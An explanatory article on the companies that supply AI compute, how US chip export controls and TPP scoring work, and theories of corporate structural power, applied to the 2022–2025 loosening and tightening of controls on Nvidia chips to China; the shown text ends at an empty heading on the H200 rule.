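# Structural power of compute suppliers over AI export controls and safety rules

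## Who supplies AI computing power, and which rules depend on them?

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, comes from specialised chips installed by the thousand in data centres. Anyone who wants to build an advanced model has to own or rent these chips. A few companies design and make the chips, one company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and a few others own most of the data centres. These chip designers, chip manufacturers, toolmakers and cloud companies are the compute suppliers.

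Since October 2022 the United States has used this industry against China by restricting sales of the best AI chips. It loosened the restrictions in 2025 and early 2026, then tightened them sharply in November and December 2026. Some researchers and legislators also want to use compute to make AI safer, for instance by having developers report very large training runs. Both kinds of rule apply to the suppliers or work through them. The suppliers therefore stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from the rules, while governments need their investment, products and cooperation.

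### From lithography machine to rented chip

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips onto silicon. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), these machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without them, but significantly less efficiently.

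ASML sells to foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The largest by far is Taiwan's TSMC, which took a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). In the same ranking, Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026); demand for AI chips kept TSMC's advanced production lines full. Those shares cover all types of chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher. Sastry and colleagues put it at about 90% of the foundry market for process generations of 10 nanometres and below, with Samsung holding the rest. That figure is from 2020, but TSMC's overall position has hardly weakened since.

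An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies share this market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). This ranking is less stable than those elsewhere in the supply chain. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. China's CXMT has reached 10% of the wider memory market but does not appear in the high-bandwidth ranking.

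Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia held about 70% of the AI chip market in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Older work, including that of Sastry and colleagues, often gives a figure of over 90%, but this refers to data-centre graphics processors, a narrower market that excludes the chips Google, Amazon and others design for their own use. AMD sells the closest American alternative to Nvidia's products, but competition from in-house designs is growing faster. Forecasters expect servers with custom chips to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. This shift does not reduce dependence on TSMC, which also makes the custom chips for all five of the largest cloud and internet companies.

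The research group Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google has the most, because of its own chips, known as TPUs. The estimates cover only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so they miss some smaller makers.

Not all of that compute is for rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the rental market, with 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, are smaller but growing fast. CoreWeave, the best known, went from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119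 Billion*. FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon’s cloud dominance as neoclouds rise* reports Synergy's forecast that all neoclouds together would pass $23 billion in revenue in 2025. The whole cloud market took in $119 billion in the last quarter of that year alone.

AI developers are mostly customers at the end of this chain. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most major developers of large models either belonged to a hyperscaler or had a compute partnership with one. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such partnerships.

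### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also matter to national security. BIS draws its main authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

A company that wants to ship a chip abroad may need an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The company must check whether the chip fits an entry on the Commerce Control List (3A090 for advanced AI chips) and whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups for this purpose, and China is in group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The company must also check whether the buyer will use the chip for a forbidden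 purpose or is on a list of restricted parties. If a licence is required, the company must apply for one unless a licence exception covers the shipment.

The outcome of an export licence application depends partly on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts out expecting to refuse and few companies apply, while under "case-by-case review", BIS and other agencies weigh each application on its facts. The review policy can matter as much as the control list. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from the first policy to the second for customers in China, subject to conditions, but kept the chips on the control list. BIS estimated in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more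 likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

BIS can also move quickly. Most US agencies have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and allow time before the final version applies, but the 2018 Act exempts export controls from those steps. BIS often issues an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments and considers changes. The rule on remote access, for example, took effect on 19 November 2026 with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that waits for the comment period may therefore be objecting to a rule it already has to obey, which is a good reason to talk to officials earlier.

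ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are not American, and many AI chips never pass through the United States, but US export rules can still cover their products through the foreign direct product rule. In outline, the rule covers a product made abroad if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. So when TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and ships it straight to a data centre in a third country, American licensing rules can still apply. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added new rules of this type in December 2024 to keep certain countries and companies from producing their own advanced chips. The version for AI chips applies worldwide, and the November 2026 rule kept that scope. The United States can regulate foreign-made products this way only as long as foreign factories and designers need American technology.

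### How the rules score a chip

To decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely, BIS gives each one a score called total processing performance (TPP). Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the central operation in AI work, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry conventionally counts this as two operations. Twice the MacTOPS figure usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet, in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second), so in practice the score is the datasheet speed times the number of bits in each input. A chip that runs at 300 teraflops on 16-bit numbers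 scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts, and if it has several processing units, their scores are added together.

The strictest part of entry 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their "performance density", the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without that second test, a buyer could get round the limit by using a larger number of small, efficient chips. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

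The table applies the formula to four Nvidia chips and one Chinese competitor, Huawei's 910C. Two of the Nvidia chips share a row because they have the same score. The 16-bit speeds for the H100, H200 and B200 come from a chip comparison by the-dsvolk. The speeds for the H20 and the 910C are the TPP figures from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* divided by 16.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 line |
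|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about half |
| Huawei 910C | 752 | 12,032 | 2.5 times |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

The H20's score is no accident. Nvidia built this chip to comply with the rules, and 2,368 falls just short of the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. To stay clear of the density test as well, a chip with that score needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon, and the large die of Nvidia's Hopper generation provides it. (The government later required a licence for the H20 anyway.)

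A technique called "sparsity" lets a chip skip zeros, which doubles its advertised speed, but BIS counts only the speed without it. The comparison by the-dsvolk labels all its speeds as sparse, but the 16-bit speeds above are the ordinary rates. Its 8-bit speed for the H200, 3,958 teraflops, is sparse. Using that speed would give a TPP of 31,664, which is twice the correct score and far above the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 specifically to include the H200.

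Published comparisons also use different TPP thresholds. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the H100 and H200 as almost ten times over the threshold, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold but not for the 4,800 one. The institute's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* also measures from 1,600 when it rates the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. It puts the chip at more than 18 times the threshold and more than 12 times the H20, and both multiples imply a TPP of about 29,000 or more.

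TPP can also measure the computing power of whole data centres. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of about 758 H200 chips or 333 B200 chips.

### Governing AI through compute

Compute-based governance means regulating AI by controlling, measuring or monitoring access to computing power. Export controls are the main example so far. The fullest case for going beyond them is a 2024 paper by Sastry and 18 colleagues, led by researchers at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

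They argue that compute matters because the amount used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months after 2010, and using more of it has reliably produced more capable models. They also argue that compute is unusually easy to govern, for four reasons.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023. A regulator that finds one still needs the owner's help to learn what is running inside.

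Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and comparing their speed, memory and connections, as the TPP formula does. Nobody has a comparable measure for researchers' talent.

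The supply chain for AI compute is also very concentrated. One company makes EUV machines and one foundry is dominant, so a government has few companies to deal with. Supply is slow to expand, so a buyer refused by the main producers cannot quickly find another source. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and talent) far lower.

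Concentration also helps the companies. A regulator that has only one firm to watch also depends on that firm's cooperation. If the firm stalls or moves its investment elsewhere, no replacement will appear for years because supply grows slowly. Sastry and colleagues present the concentrated supply chain chiefly as an advantage for policymakers, though they list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute and warn that cloud credit subsidies can strengthen the largest providers.

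Governments already rely on suppliers for basic facts and for much of the checking done before any official sees the file. Under the 2025 text of entry 3A090, a foundry that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip. To overcome the presumption, either an approved or authorised designer must vouch for the chip's scores, or the foundry or an approved packaging company must attest that the transistor count is below a limit, generally 30 billion. In some cases the designer must give information to the foundry, which then reports it to BIS.

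The other tools of compute-based governance would mostly work in a similar way. The main ones, some in force and some only proposals, are these:

- Export controls forbid or license the sale of chips, memory and chipmaking equipment to particular countries, buyers or uses.
- Remote-access controls do the same for people who use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet without taking delivery of them.
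- Know-your-customer rules oblige cloud companies to identify who rents their computing power.
- Compute thresholds bring a model or its developer under a rule once training passes a set amount of computation, such as the 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.
- Reporting duties make developers or cloud companies tell the government about large training runs and large clusters of chips.
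- A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip as it changes hands.
- Location verification checks, by technical means or by inspection, where an exported chip is.
- Workload monitoring would let a regulator learn what kind of job a data centre is running, ideally without exposing the customer's data.
- Hardware mechanisms would build limits into the chips themselves, for instance a cap on how many can work together or a lock that several parties must open before a risky training run.
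- Public compute programmes give researchers and smaller developers access to chips they could not afford, either in government-owned facilities or as credits with the existing cloud companies.

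## What is structural power, and how does it differ from lobbying?

Companies can influence a government by hiring lobbyists, donating to campaigns, arranging meetings with ministers and getting their supporters into government jobs. Political scientists call this instrumental power. Companies can also have structural power, which is influence they have without asking for anything. Officials need the jobs companies create, the factories they build and the products nobody else makes, so officials hesitate to pass rules that could put these at risk. Stricter laws on lobbying and donations would reduce instrumental power but not structural power, because officials would still need what the companies provide.

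Most real cases involve both structural and instrumental power. *Politics is no Match for Business* (Blokland) reports that Tesla planned to start with 12,000 employees at its car factory in Brandenburg, an eastern German state with about 1.1 million workers. Other German states had wanted the factory too. Elon Musk used instrumental power when he met Brandenburg's prime minister and economy minister, but they would have had good reason to please Tesla without those meetings. Their help had limits, since at the start of 2022 Tesla still had only provisional permits, months after it had meant to begin production.

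### Why officials worry about investment before anyone threatens to withdraw it

The political scientist Charles Lindblom had helped to found pluralism, the theory that policy comes out of bargaining among many competing interest groups. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he concluded that business has a "privileged position" that other interest groups lack. This is because companies decide where to build, which technology to use and how to organise the work, and these choices do much to shape the economy. Consumers, Blokland explains, can only veto them by refusing to buy. Voters, meanwhile, hold the government responsible for jobs, prices and growth.

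Lindblom took the argument further in "The Market as Prison" (1982). A government can forbid a company to do many things, but it cannot order the company to invest, so it has to offer an inducement, usually the prospect of profit. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters might like the idea, but no party that expects to govern would do it, because it would foresee unemployment rising and capital leaving. Nobody would need to organise this punishment, since each employer would be responding to its own higher costs.

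The sociologist Fred Block worked out the mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, which Jacobin reprinted in 2020 as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Block argues that officials of any ideology need a healthy economy, because it pays for the state through taxes and borrowing and because governments lose public support in a slump. Private investors largely determine how healthy the economy is, so together they have a veto over policy. Each investor considers wages, markets, taxes and the general political climate, and Block calls the sum of their judgements "business confidence".

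He then describes what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and tries to make major reforms. Speculators sell the currency because they expect inflation. Companies raise prices to protect their profits, the trade balance worsens and capital flees. The government either gives up its programme or imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. The controls frighten domestic companies, which stop investing. Unemployment then rises and the government loses its support. None of this requires a conspiracy. Lobbying makes such reforms less likely in the first place, but Block considers it secondary, "the icing on the cake".

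His evidence for that ranking comes from outside the United States. Left-wing parties in several parliamentary democracies have governed with few businesspeople in office, little business money and little receptiveness to business lobbyists. Yet Block (1987) observes in *Revising State Theory* that, with relatively few exceptions, they avoided strongly anticapitalist policies and usually made significant concessions to business. This is suggestive, but some of those parties may have been moderate to begin with, in which case fear of disinvestment had little to do with their policies.

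Block also describes when the veto should fail. In a major war, the government controls capital flows, military production keeps the economy busy, and a company that disrupts the war effort risks public anger. In a deep depression, investment has already collapsed, so a threat to withhold it has little effect. Governments expanded their role most in these periods and during postwar reconstruction. US controls on AI chips also have a security purpose, but the US government has not taken charge of investment as it would in a major war, so the wartime exception does not obviously apply.

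### When investment need not fall

The theory assumes that a policy which takes money from investors will reduce investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested this with a formal model and found it holds only in part. With suitable taxes and transfers, a government could divide consumption between wage earners and owners of capital in almost any way it liked, and private investment would continue.

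An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. A company can spend $100 million on a plant that will earn $10 million a year, a return of 10%. The government taxes profits at 50% but lets the company deduct the whole investment from its other profits at once. The deduction saves $50 million in tax, so the plant costs the company only $50 million. The company keeps $5 million a year after tax, which is still a return of 10%, so it has the same reason to build as before. The owners pay the tax out of money they would otherwise have taken for themselves.

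The result changes if the company expects the same tax and deduction to begin next year. If it builds now, it pays the full $100 million with no deduction, but it will keep only $5 million a year. Its return falls to 5%, so it does better to wait. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that policies of this general type, which do not harm investment once in force, still reduce it while investors anticipate them. A government therefore depends on investors most between the first serious talk of a policy and the day it takes effect.

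For export controls, this is partly good news for the regulator. BIS can issue rules that take effect immediately, which shortens the waiting period. But a chip company that loses its Chinese customers gets no deduction to offset the lost sales. The government would have to compensate it in another way, such as with subsidies or its own orders, so the more hopeful half of the result applies less easily to export controls.

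### What each kind of power can do

Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, describe structural power as a signal. Officials learn from it that a proposal may drive investment away, but they still have to work out what would keep that investment. Structural power therefore matters most at the start, when officials decide which options to consider, while lobbying matters more once they are choosing the wording. A firm that governments badly need may still lobby hard, because an exemption or a threshold can be worth a great deal of money.

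The warning also varies in strength. According to Hacker and Pierson, it depends on how easily a firm can move its assets and whether officials believe it would. There is no warning if a policy does not threaten profits. Many policies hurt some firms and help others, so the warning is mixed. A chip designer that wants to sell abroad and a cloud company that wants the same chips at home could easily disagree about an export ban.

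Hacker and Pierson test these ideas on American social policy before and after the Great Depression. Until the 1930s the states set most of that policy, and a company that disliked one state's laws could move to another. The reforms that passed were ones employers wanted or hardly noticed. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed 25,000 employers about automatic compensation for workplace accidents, and 95% were in favour. Compensation laws then spread rapidly. Old-age pensions threatened to cost more. By 1929 only six states had pension laws, and about 1,000 people in the whole country received a pension.

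The Depression moved social policy to the federal government. Leaving the United States was much harder than leaving Ohio, so employers lost much of their structural power and had to rely on lobbying. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 despite their opposition. The shift to federal policy fits this history well, but the Depression had also turned the public against business, as Hacker and Pierson acknowledge, and that alone would have made lobbying harder.

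Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers usually got what they wanted while salience was low, meaning that the public and politicians paid the issue little attention. Most politicians saw no reward in mastering takeover law, so they deferred to people who already understood it, most of whom worked for companies. When voters began to care, politicians had a reason to learn the subject and compete over it, and the managers' expertise counted for less. Total processing performance (TPP), a measure that US export controls use to decide which chips to restrict, is at least as obscure as takeover law.

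Culpepper's argument applies mainly to instrumental power. A scandal can make a lobbyist unwelcome without making a factory less useful. Structural power should therefore hold up better when an issue gets more public attention, and it may grow if voters are worried about jobs.

### Firms depend on governments too

In October 2008 the British and American governments each wanted all their large banks, including the healthy ones, to take public capital together, so that taking it would not mark a bank as weak. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the two rescues in "Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States" (2014). In Britain, HSBC refused the money. It earned most of its revenue elsewhere, so it could risk annoying the British government. The government ended up with large stakes in two troubled banks, RBS and Lloyds. Healthy American banks did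 not want the money either, but they took it because their future profits depended on the American market and its regulators. American taxpayers shared in the gains when the banks recovered.

American banks were famous for their lobbying, yet they had less leverage in this negotiation than HSBC had in London, which is a problem for anyone who measures business power by lobbying. Woll (2016), who compared bailouts in four European countries, also argues that studies of finance pay too much attention to lobbying, even in the United States, where it is most developed. Woll accepts that lobbying may well have shaped earlier bank regulation.

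HSBC's refusal shows that firms can also use structural power deliberately. Lindblom and Block describe investors who react to policy without any political aim, whereas HSBC made a choice in a negotiation. Its power was still structural because it came from the bank's position outside Britain rather than from donations or friends in government. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, therefore treats structural power as a mutual dependence between states and large firms. It need not operate automatically, and it does not guarantee that the firm wins. A firm's leverage depends on how much the government needs it compared with how much it needs the government.

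States can also hold structural power. In *States and Markets* (1988), Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, used the term more broadly to mean the power to shape the framework in which states, companies and people deal with one another. In her account, this power came from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Strange argued that the many contemporaries who thought the United States was in decline were overlooking how much of this framework it still controlled.

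Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied a similar idea to networks in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Global networks for money, data and goods tend to run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over one can watch what passes through it or use it as a chokepoint to cut others off. In 2012, for example, the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. Farrell and Newman add that a state needs suitable laws and agencies at home to do this. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States comparable control over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

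### A small decision model

A simple model makes it easier to separate these influences. Suppose that a government is deciding whether to adopt a security rule that a company dislikes. It adopts the rule if

B > p × L

B is the security benefit that officials expect from the rule. p is the chance, in their view, that the company will respond by cutting or moving its investment. L is the loss if it does, minus whatever other companies would invest in its place.

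The numbers here are invented, and amounts are in billions of dollars. The company plans to invest 80, and competitors would replace half of that, so L is 40. Officials think there is a 20% chance of losing the investment, which makes the expected loss 8. They value the security benefit at 10, so they adopt the rule. The table shows three changes that would each reverse this decision.

| Situation | B | p | L | p × L | Decision |
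|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20% | 40 | 8 | Adopt |
| Officials come to fear that the company will move abroad | 10 | 30% | 40 | 12 | Drop |
| Competitors could replace only a quarter of the investment | 10 | 20% | 60 | 12 | Drop |
| Lobbyists persuade officials that the rule would achieve less | 7 | 20% | 40 | 8 | Drop |

An investment threat raises p, being hard to replace raises L, and lobbying lowers B. The government drops the rule in all three cases, so you can't tell from the outcome alone which influence was at work. But to counter a threat, officials need better information about the company's plans. To reduce dependence on one supplier, they need more suppliers, and to counter lobbying, they need their own analysts.

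This account is simplified. Lobbyists also talk about jobs and investment, so they can raise p and L too. B may be low only because officials doubt that the rule will work, which involves no corporate power. A government can also adopt a weaker rule, such as one with a higher threshold. And a company that is hard to replace can raise both B and L, because a foreign rival that loses access to its products has no other supplier. Its importance could therefore make strict rules more or less likely, depending on which term grows faster.

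The company's threat to leave is credible only if leaving would cost it less than complying. If complying with the rule would cost it 3 a year and moving abroad would cost the equivalent of 15 a year, it will stay, even if its executives publicly say otherwise. HSBC could credibly refuse because it had relatively little to lose in Britain.

### Three objections

The political scientist David Vogel objected that business power changes too much over time to be a permanent feature of capitalism. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), he described how American companies lost many fights over pollution, consumer protection and workplace safety from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, then recovered much of their influence, although the United States was a market economy throughout. Vogel argued that this happened because voters ask more of business when they take prosperity for granted and less when they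 worry about the economy. Other critics, as summarised by Hacker and Pierson, noted that policy varies widely between market economies.

Hacker and Pierson reply that structural power varies. In the model, losing a factory matters more when jobs are scarce, so L rises in a weak economy and business gains influence, as Vogel found. Block expected business to lose its veto in a depression. Both claims can be true, because in an ordinary downturn there is still plenty of investment to lose, while in a collapse most of it has already gone and the rule makes little difference. But a theory that predicts more business power in bad times and less in very bad times can fit almost any history unless its defenders say in advance which kind of time they are looking at.

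Structural power may leave no trace. If officials drop an idea because they expect companies to react badly, there is no vote to count and perhaps no meeting to record. The record would look the same if nobody had cared about the idea. Looking only at open conflicts can also mislead. Hacker and Pierson imagine a legislature choosing between two proposals, both mild compared with what reformers wanted. If employers lose that vote, they appear weak, but they may have already won when the stronger proposals dropped off the agenda.

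The opposite mistake is to assume that whoever benefits from a policy caused it. Many employers eventually accepted Social Security, but that does not mean they wanted it in 1935. Some saw no chance of repeal, and others adapted their own pension schemes to it. Anyone who claims that a company shaped a policy therefore needs evidence of what the company wanted beforehand.

Hacker and Pierson address both difficulties by working out what else would be true if structural power were at work, and then checking each point. For the early American states, they looked at which reforms passed, which failed, and whether the pattern changed once the federal government took over. They also looked at what officials wrote at the time. State commissions repeatedly cited the danger to local business as their reason for delaying reform, which is about as close as a historian can get to direct evidence of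 an anticipated reaction.

Companies may also be bluffing. They know their own plans better than officials do, and a company that intends to stay gains by pretending that it might leave. Since p is only what officials believe, a convincing bluff works as well as a real threat. That influence is real, but it depends on persuasion and the government's ignorance, so it is closer to lobbying than to structural power. Later events only partly reveal who was bluffing. If a government adopts a rule and the investment continues, the company was probably bluffing, unless officials had already softened the rule enough to keep the investment. If the government gives in, the threat is never tested.

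### Four tests

These objections lead to four questions about any case in which a government softened or dropped a rule. One answer will rarely be conclusive, because each has a possible innocent explanation that another answer can help rule out.

1. Did policy move before firms acted? Structural power predicts that officials will sometimes retreat before companies lobby or cut investment, and that they will give lost investment or supply as their reason. If the change came only after a campaign of meetings and donations, instrumental power is the simpler explanation. The order of events is weak evidence without a document or statement that shows the officials' reasons, and private lobbying may have started long before anyone reported it.

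2. Was the threat credible? The company must have had somewhere else to go, and going there must have cost it less than complying. Factories that take years to build make poor threats once they are standing, although plans for the next factory are still easy to move. A company that earns most of its money in the country that regulates it is in the position of the American banks in 2008.

3. Did equally active but less essential firms do worse? If lobbying explains the outcome, companies that spent similar amounts and had similar access should have done about equally well. If structural power explains it, the companies that were hardest to replace should have done better. A fair comparison needs firms that wanted similar things, since a small exemption is easier to win than the repeal of a whole rule.

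4. Did influence fall when salience rose? A sharp fall points to the quiet, expert lobbying that Culpepper described. If influence survived heavy public attention, it probably rested on something that officials still needed. New information can confuse this test, because an event that makes voters notice a risk may also convince officials that the rule would do more good than they had thought.

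## Which chip export controls were loosened, and how?

You need exact dates to check whether policy moved before firms did, but several dates for export controls are easy to confuse. A president may announce a sale weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the rule that permits it. BIS can also act without publishing anything, by sending one company a letter that imposes a licence requirement or by approving that company's application. A licensed sale may still not happen. In 2025 and 2026, Nvidia held licences for chips that the Chinese government mostly would not let Nvidia's customers import.

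### Two rules and three redesigned chips

The controls on AI chips began in August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed an export licence to send A100 and H100 chips, or systems containing them, to China or Russia. Nvidia recounts this in its quarterly report of August 2026. In August 2022, it estimated that about $400 million of that quarter's sales were at risk.

BIS followed on 7 October 2022 with a general rule, which created entry 3A090. The first version covered a chip only if it had both a calculation speed equivalent to a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a rate of data exchange with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow connections between chips slow down the whole cluster.

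Nvidia reduced the link speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. These chips needed no export licence, and for most AI work they calculated as fast as the originals.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with the performance-density test, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences too, as did several less powerful products, including the RTX 4090 gaming graphics card. The rule also covered exports to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they were. Nvidia said that China and the other affected countries had recently provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue.

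Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which had a TPP just under the lower tier of the new limits. Nvidia cut its calculation speed heavily but gave it fast memory, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350 for the H100. A model generating text repeatedly reads its parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits it more than calculation speed does. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them. TPP does not measure memory speed, so the H20 stayed legal to sell without a licence for more than a year.

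### The worldwide rule that BIS did not enforce

BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers the country was in.

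The first tier was the United States and 18 close allies, which could import chips almost freely. Most of the world fell into the second tier. By default, each of those countries could import about 790 million TPP of chips through 2027, roughly 50,000 H100s, and companies that met security conditions could apply to build more. The third tier was China and other countries under a US arms embargo, where the existing restrictions would continue.

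Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime. The announcement did not itself remove the rule from the regulations. BIS also promised a replacement, but more than a year later Nvidia was still telling investors that the replacement's scope and timing were uncertain. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that he did not think the rule was worth replacing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

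The revenue the rule put at stake is hard to estimate. Customers based outside the United States provided 35% of Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July 2025, or about $32 billion. The amount at risk was probably much smaller, because that figure includes sales to close allies, sales of gaming products, and sales to foreign manufacturers that build servers for American buyers. Even so, the decision not to enforce the rule had a wider reach than anything BIS later did for China, because it let most countries go on buying chips without a national limit.

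### The H20: stopped by letter, released for a price

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, which closed the gap that TPP had left. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, without publishing a new rule.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for parts it had promised to buy, because the chip had almost no other market (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It told investors to expect $8 billion less H20 revenue the following quarter (Alpha Spread, *Q1-2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). These lost sales total $10.5 billion, which should not be added to the $4.5 billion charge because one is lost revenue and the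 other is a cost Nvidia had already incurred.

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Officials began reviewing applications in late July, and a few Chinese customers had licences by late August, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). BIS started approving applications but left the April requirement and the published rules unchanged, so the policy could have been reversed again without notice.

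On 11 August President Trump confirmed that, as a condition of the approvals, Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD accepted the same terms for its China chip, the MI308. The condition had no precedent in export licensing.

The government never put this arrangement into a regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia described it to investors as an expectation that officials had expressed, and warned that a demand for a share of revenue could expose the company to lawsuits. A lawsuit could have relied on the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, or on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The administration could have defended the payments as voluntary, although a company that cannot sell without a licence has little freedom to refuse. The companies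 were also unlikely to sue the agency that decided their licence applications.

The arrangement soon hardly mattered, because Chinese customers bought very few H20s. The table compares Nvidia's actual sales with those it had expected, or could have made without the licence requirement.

| Nvidia's quarter | Possible H20 sales to China | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $7.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
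| May–July 2025 | $8 billion | none |
| August–October 2025 | $2–5 billion | about $50 million |

The range of $2–5 billion for the autumn quarter is what Nvidia said in August it thought it could sell, according to Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations*. The actual figure comes from VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call, which says that large orders never arrived. In its annual report, Nvidia put total revenue under the August licences at about $60 million. The government's 15% share of that would be about $9 million, compared with $300–750 million if Nvidia had sold what it thought possible in the autumn quarter alone. Some of the unsold stock went to buyers outside China, and Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million of these H20 sales, which needed no licence.

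By this point the main obstacle was the Chinese government. After members of the US Congress proposed mandatory security features for AI chips, it publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but the question discouraged customers. In September 2025 China's competition regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken a condition of its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. China had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. According to the regulator, Nvidia broke this condition by offering them degraded products, which it had done to obey American law.

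### The H200 rule

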